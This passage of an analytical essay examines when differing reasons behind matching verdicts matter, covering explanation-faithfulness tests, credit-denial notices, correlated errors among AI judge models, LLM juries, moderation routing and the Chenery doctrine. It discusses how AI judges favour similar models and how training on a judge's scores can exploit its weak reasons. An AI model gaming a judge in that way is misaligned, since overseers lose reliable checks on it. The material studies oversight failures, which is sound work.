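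- **Infidelity** applies to explanations that give each feature a number. It is the average squared difference between the change those numbers predict and the actual change, over a chosen set of edits. A low value is better.

Suppose a model rejects an ad that is too long and has hashtags and spelling mistakes. Hashtags and spelling mistakes do little harm separately, but together they make an ad look like spam.

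| Faults in the ad | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Length only | 0.5 |
| Hashtags only | 0.2 |
| Spelling only | 0.2 |
| Length and hashtags | 0.7 |
| Length and spelling | 0.6 |
| Hashtags and spelling | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.9 |

One explanation gives 0.4 for length, 0.1 for hashtags and 0.1 for spelling. Each figure is how much that fault would add to the probability for an ad with no other faults. The rival explanation gives 0.1 for length, 0.3 for hashtags and 0.2 for spelling. Each of these figures is how much the probability would fall if someone corrected that fault alone. Both sets of figures are accurate. For the tests that need a named feature, it is the one with the highest figure, which is length in the first explanation and hashtags in the second.

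| Test | Explanation naming length | Explanation naming hashtags | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | length |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | hashtags |
| Infidelity, correcting one fault at a time | 0.047 | 0 | hashtags |
| Infidelity, correcting two faults at a time | 0.040 | 0.087 | length |

The explanation that cites length scores better on sufficiency, because length by itself counts most against the ad. The one that cites hashtags scores better on comprehensiveness, because the ad would still look like spam if someone shortened it. Either explanation can score better on infidelity, depending on which edits the tester chooses.

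Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace such conflicts to three choices, which they use to describe eight existing tests:

| Choice | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons: which altered inputs to try | the input with only the named features | the input without the named features | inputs with a chosen set of edits |
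| Assessment: what counts in the explanation's favour | the score stays high | the score falls | the predicted change is close to the actual one |
| Aggregation: how to combine the results | only one result | only one result | average |

Aggregation matters more in other tests. One of the eight uses the correlation between predicted and actual changes instead of an average error. An explanation whose figures were all double the correct values could have a perfect correlation and still score badly on infidelity.

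According to Shanklin and colleagues, the tests give different results because an explanation of this kind is ambiguous. "Length" could mean that the ad's length was enough to get it rejected, or that the ad would have passed if it had been shorter. Sufficiency roughly tests the first claim, and comprehensiveness the second. The choice between them depends on what people will take the explanation to mean and what they will use it for.

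This seems right for the ad, where more accurate measurement wouldn't remove the conflict. But the analysis covers only tests that alter the input. Whether "I carried the 1" faithfully describes how Claude added 36 and 59 depends on the steps inside the model, and none of these choices would settle that.

### What a lender has to disclose

Under US law, a lender that refuses someone credit must send an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues quote the official interpretation of the rules, under which the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A plausible reason is therefore not enough. One purpose of the notices is to discourage discrimination, and a lender could defeat that purpose by citing a harmless factor that had nothing to do with the refusal. Another purpose is to help applicants correct errors and improve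 their applications.

The rules don't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed one based on a version of SHAP. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would have approved, divides the difference in their scores among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

In a notice, the lender explains why it refused the application rather than approving it, so the foil is approval. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should therefore be an applicant who only just qualifies. An example in the official interpretation similarly compares the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the illustration given for it uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Compared with someone that strong, an applicant might appear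 to fall short on factors that were good enough for approval.

Deciding what to do is harder when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5 points, respectively.

| Factor | Share under the Wells Fargo method | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
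|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and credit inquiries. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores more than 6 points above the reference, and this applicant scores 9.5 points above it. Correcting just one of the named factors would leave the applicant 6.5 or 7 points above the reference, which is too high. If the record of heavy credit use is a mistake, correcting it would bring that down to 5.5, and the lender would approve the application. But the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that record.

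Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice but fail in other cases. If either of two faults were enough for a penalty, correcting only one would not remove the penalty, so neither would appear as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules and purposes of the notices support a reference near the approval threshold but don't settle how to treat interactions between factors.

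The Wells Fargo method already groups related features, so a lender could avoid the problem in this example by treating the short history and the heavy credit use as a single factor. The pair would then have a share of 4 and come first in the notice. To act on the notice, the applicant would also need to know that correcting either one would be enough.

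## When is a difference in reasons harmless or useful?

An applicant who has been refused credit needs to know the lender's actual reasons. But a manager who only wants to know whether an ad breaks the client's limit doesn't need two reviewers to reach their verdict for the same reasons. If their reasons differ, their agreement may even be stronger evidence that the verdict is right.

### Agreement from independent grounds

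Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They agree on 0.82 of the questions, and their shared verdict is then right with probability

0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.988

If two judges are each right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions and their errors always coincide, they agree on every question, including the 10% they get wrong, so the second judge adds nothing. Judges whose errors are independent disagree on 18% of the questions, which shows a manager relying on them where to look more closely.

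Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If the correlation between the two judges' errors is ρ, their shared verdict is right with probability

(0.81 + 0.09ρ) / (0.82 + 0.18ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, this is about 0.94, so a moderate correlation already removes more than half of the benefit.

Different reasons produce independent errors only if whatever misleads one judge doesn't also mislead the other. A reviewer who checks an ad's length and one who checks its spelling will both go wrong if someone sends them an old version. Two reviewers who both check length can still make different mistakes if one uses a character counter and the other checks whether the ad fits a printed template.

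### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models agree beyond this. Their measure, CAPA, works like Cohen's kappa, except that the expected agreement is calculated from the models' accuracies, assuming independent errors. For the two judges, the expected agreement is 0.82, and CAPA is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if their errors always coincide. On multiple-choice questions, two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

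In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine judge models marked other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Controlling for the accuracy of the judged models, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

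This can happen without favouritism, because a judge without a reference answer tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. The result is equally bad for an overseer, since the judge is least useful on those mistakes.

Differences between models also helped in training. Goel and colleagues had small models label examples and trained larger models on the labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. The larger models gained more on tasks where they had initially differed more from the small ones (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). Presumably, a model has less to learn from a supervisor whose mistakes it already makes.

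The third, less welcome finding is that among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. All of these results are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable. They also concern errors, not reasons. Similar mechanisms tend to produce similar mistakes, but two models can fail on the same question for different reasons.

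### Unanimous and wrong

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested four newer models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model attempted every problem once without seeing the others' work. The table shows how often all four gave the same answer and how often that answer was wrong.

| Test | Majority answer right | All four agree | Right when all four agree | All four agree on a wrong answer (share of all problems) |
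|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option exam questions) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

On every test, a unanimous answer was more likely to be right than the majority answer was in general. Part of the reason is that wrong answers can scatter. Suppose that M models all err on a share *e* of the problems, and that an erring model gives the most popular wrong answer with probability *s*. If that is the only wrong answer they ever share, they agree on a wrong answer in

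*s*^M × *e*

of all problems. If four models all err on 20% of problems and *s* is 0.5, this is 0.0625 × 0.2, or about 1.3%. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so *s* is 1 and the figure is the full 20%.

The panel was unanimous on 26 of the 198 GPQA problems and wrong on six of those. Liu inspected the six and found that two were grading errors, in which the models' answer was right but in a different format. In the other four problems, the models had all relied on the same convention or assumption, so their agreement was little more evidence than a single model's answer. In one, all four models gave an enthalpy per mole when the reference answer was per gram, which is arguably the right quantity in the wrong units. In another, about a particle accelerator, they all counted the accelerating phase in the same way and arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

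The overall scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are low for models this strong, so the grader may have marked other right answers wrong. That would make unanimous answers look less reliable than they are.

Liu also found that errors had an average correlation of 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. If two yes-or-no judges with 90% accuracy had these correlations, then when they agreed, they would be right about 92.4%, 93.8% and 94.2% of the time, compared with 98.8% for independent judges. Using models from different developers therefore helps, but their errors are still far from independent.

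How much using different models helps also depends on the task. Liu compared panels of the same size and average accuracy. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, four different models did 12.5 points better than four answers from one model. On the 2025 competition and on GPQA, the advantage was close to zero.

### Different reasoning as a signal

An overseer might also use the reasons to decide which cases need a person. Wawer and Chudziak propose this for content moderation in *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*. Five copies of DeepSeek-V3, told to emphasise different values such as preventing harm or free expression, decide whether to keep or remove a post and explain why. A program then sorts the posts by whether the explanations are similar and whether the verdicts agree. The system acts on the verdicts if they agree and otherwise sends the post to a person.

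Wawer and Chudziak tried this on 600 posts that people had already rated for hatefulness. The last column shows how much those ratings varied, measured by their standard deviation.

| Explanations | Verdicts | Posts | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | different | 85 | 0.813 |
| Different | different | 361 | 0.763 |
| Similar | same | 23 | 0.667 |
| Different | same | 131 | 0.356 |

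They had expected people to disagree most about posts on which the models reasoned alike but reached different verdicts. Disagreement was highest on those posts, but not significantly higher than on posts where both the reasoning and the verdicts differed.

In the last row, which is more relevant here, people disagreed least about posts on which the models reached the same verdict by different reasoning. We would expect this if agreement from different grounds is better evidence, or if the clearest cases are those in which every consideration supports the same verdict. The support is weak, because the five copies share one underlying model, so their errors are probably far from independent, and because the similarity score compares the wording of explanations rather than the causes of the verdicts. There were also only 23 posts with similar explanations and the same verdict. If human disagreement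 about such posts stayed high in a larger sample, that would be a reason to send them to a person too.

### Settling a case without settling why

People who have to live together often need to make decisions before they agree on reasons. The legal scholar Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that courts depend on being able to do this. Participants in a legal dispute try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and leave fundamental principles aside. When they can't agree on an abstract principle, they move to something more specific. Sunstein thinks this makes society more stable and lets people with different values show each other respect.

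The two reviewers who reject ads for length have an agreement of this kind. They share the narrow reason "over 100 characters", but length matters to one because the client set a limit and to the other because short ads are quicker to check. The reviewer who goes by length and the one who goes by hashtags share only the verdict.

People can also agree on a principle but disagree about verdicts. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, points out that people who write a constitution often agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", but not on what it implies in particular cases. An AI developer and a model's users could similarly agree that the model should be "fair" but disagree about most of its verdicts.

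Sunstein (1996), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives reasoning by analogy as an example of how lawyers manage without a full theory. They compare a new case with one already decided, but they still need some idea of which features of the old case mattered. So even an incomplete agreement has to include a reason specific enough to apply to the next case.

### Decisions that depend on their stated grounds

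US law treats government agencies more strictly. In the late 1930s, a utility company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The SEC made them give up these shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, while other shareholders could exchange theirs for stock in the new company. The SEC had found no fraud, but said it was applying principles the courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

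In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the majority found that those principles didn't forbid the purchases. The SEC also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified the order. The majority accepted that the SEC might have been able to forbid the purchases on that ground, but the order couldn't stand because the SEC hadn't given that ground when it made the order. The Chenery rule is that a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it at the time.

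Other decisions don't have to meet this standard. A higher court upholds a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, since sending the case back would only waste time. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated. The Court's majority in *Chenery* (1943) treated agencies differently because Congress had given certain policy judgments to the SEC rather than the courts. A court that supplied its own policy reason would be making a judgment that Congress had given to the agency.

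Justice Hugo Black dissented because he thought the SEC's grounds were clear enough and the Court was merely asking it to "use more words". The SEC then reached the same result on new grounds, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. The managers were no better off, but the SEC had now explained how managers could use their position to influence a reorganisation for their own gain. The Court could check that explanation against the powers Congress had granted the SEC.

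In a case about flavoured e-cigarettes, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) acknowledged that this rule conflicts with the principle that courts should ignore harmless errors. The Court left most of the conflict unresolved, but it said that sending a decision back is pointless when the error clearly had no bearing on the result, for instance when many findings support the decision and only one is unsound. Similarly, if an ad has several faults that each justify rejection, a mistake about one of them doesn't change the verdict. This exception doesn't cover an agency that might have reached the same result by reasoning it never used.

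Some critics want to relax the rule further. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that it is sometimes sensible to accept reasons an agency supplies later. *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a commentary by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, reports that a federal appeals court has suggested the rule may not apply to pure questions about what a statute means. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that each statute has a single best meaning, which judges can work out for themselves. If so, an agency's wrong reason for the right reading does little harm. The same could be said of a judge model that marks sums, because its reasons matter less when someone else can check the answer directly than when the task is to exercise judgment.

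The Chenery rule also concerns stated reasons. It prevents an agency from replacing its reasons after it has made a decision, but it doesn't show that the reasons in the record actually led to that decision.

### When the difference matters

A difference in reasons is harmless if the verdicts will go on matching and nobody needs to use the reasons.

The verdicts may stop matching on new kinds of cases, such as long ads without hashtags. A developer who expects only the kinds of input used in testing can tolerate a difference in reasons that a developer with more varied users can't.

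Matching verdicts may also diverge because someone exploits one of the reasons behind them. Suppose that half of all ads are acceptable and that two independent judges are each right 90% of the time on both good and bad ads. When both accept an ad, they are right 98.8% of the time. If advertisers then find a phrase that makes the second judge accept anything, a joint acceptance is right only 90% of the time. If the phrase works on both judges, it is right only 50% of the time. Different reasons therefore offer some protection against exploitation, as long as at least one is hard to exploit. Training a model on a judge's scores can have the same effect as the advertisers' search, even though nobody intends to cheat.

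Sometimes people need the reason because they will act on it or challenge it. An advertiser, for example, has to know what to change. In other cases, a decision that would be lawful on one ground is unlawful on another. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, describes how US officials asked ChatGPT whether descriptions of humanities grants related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and cancelled more than 1,400 grants on the basis of its answers. ChatGPT flagged one grant, for a documentary about a massacre, because the event affected Black civil rights. The government argued that ChatGPT's output was only context for its decisions. In May 2026 a federal court held that the government had adopted the classifications and rationales as its own, and that the cancellations were unconstitutional. The objection was to the grounds for choosing the grants,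 so showing that a human official would have cancelled the same number would not have answered it.

A shared verdict can also become a precedent. Suppose a manager shows newcomers an ad that both reviewers rejected, which was too long and had hashtags. A newcomer who receives a 90-character ad with hashtags can't tell from the example whether to reject it. The reviewers need to agree that length was the fault, but not on why the client dislikes long ads.

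### Good reasons and bad ones

It also matters whether both reasons are good. Suppose the client's brief limits length and allows hashtags. One reviewer judges length by eye and is right 90% of the time, with errors that have nothing to do with hashtags. The other goes by hashtags, which is a bad reason. In the first batch of ads, hashtags indicated excess length correctly in 96 ads out of 100, so when the two reviewers agree, they are right with probability

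(0.90 × 0.96) / (0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04) ≈ 0.995

Among ads in which the two faults occur independently, the hashtag reviewer is right only half the time, and the figure becomes

(0.90 × 0.50) / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.90

A bad reason can thus be excellent evidence as long as it happens to accompany a good one, and become worthless when it no longer does. The manager might notice the change, because the reviewers would then disagree on 50% of ads instead of 13%. A second reviewer who measured length another way would remain useful no matter how advertisers used hashtags.

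Now suppose the brief both limits length and bans hashtags. Each reviewer then has a good reason for every rejection but enforces only one of the two requirements, so the manager should reject an ad if either reviewer does. Suppose that out of 100 ads, 25 are only too long, 25 only contain hashtags, 25 have both faults and 25 have neither. The reviewers disagree on 50 ads, and the manager gets all 100 right. If the manager replaced the hashtag reviewer with a second length reviewer, the two would agree on every ad and would wrongly accept the 25 whose only fault is hashtags.
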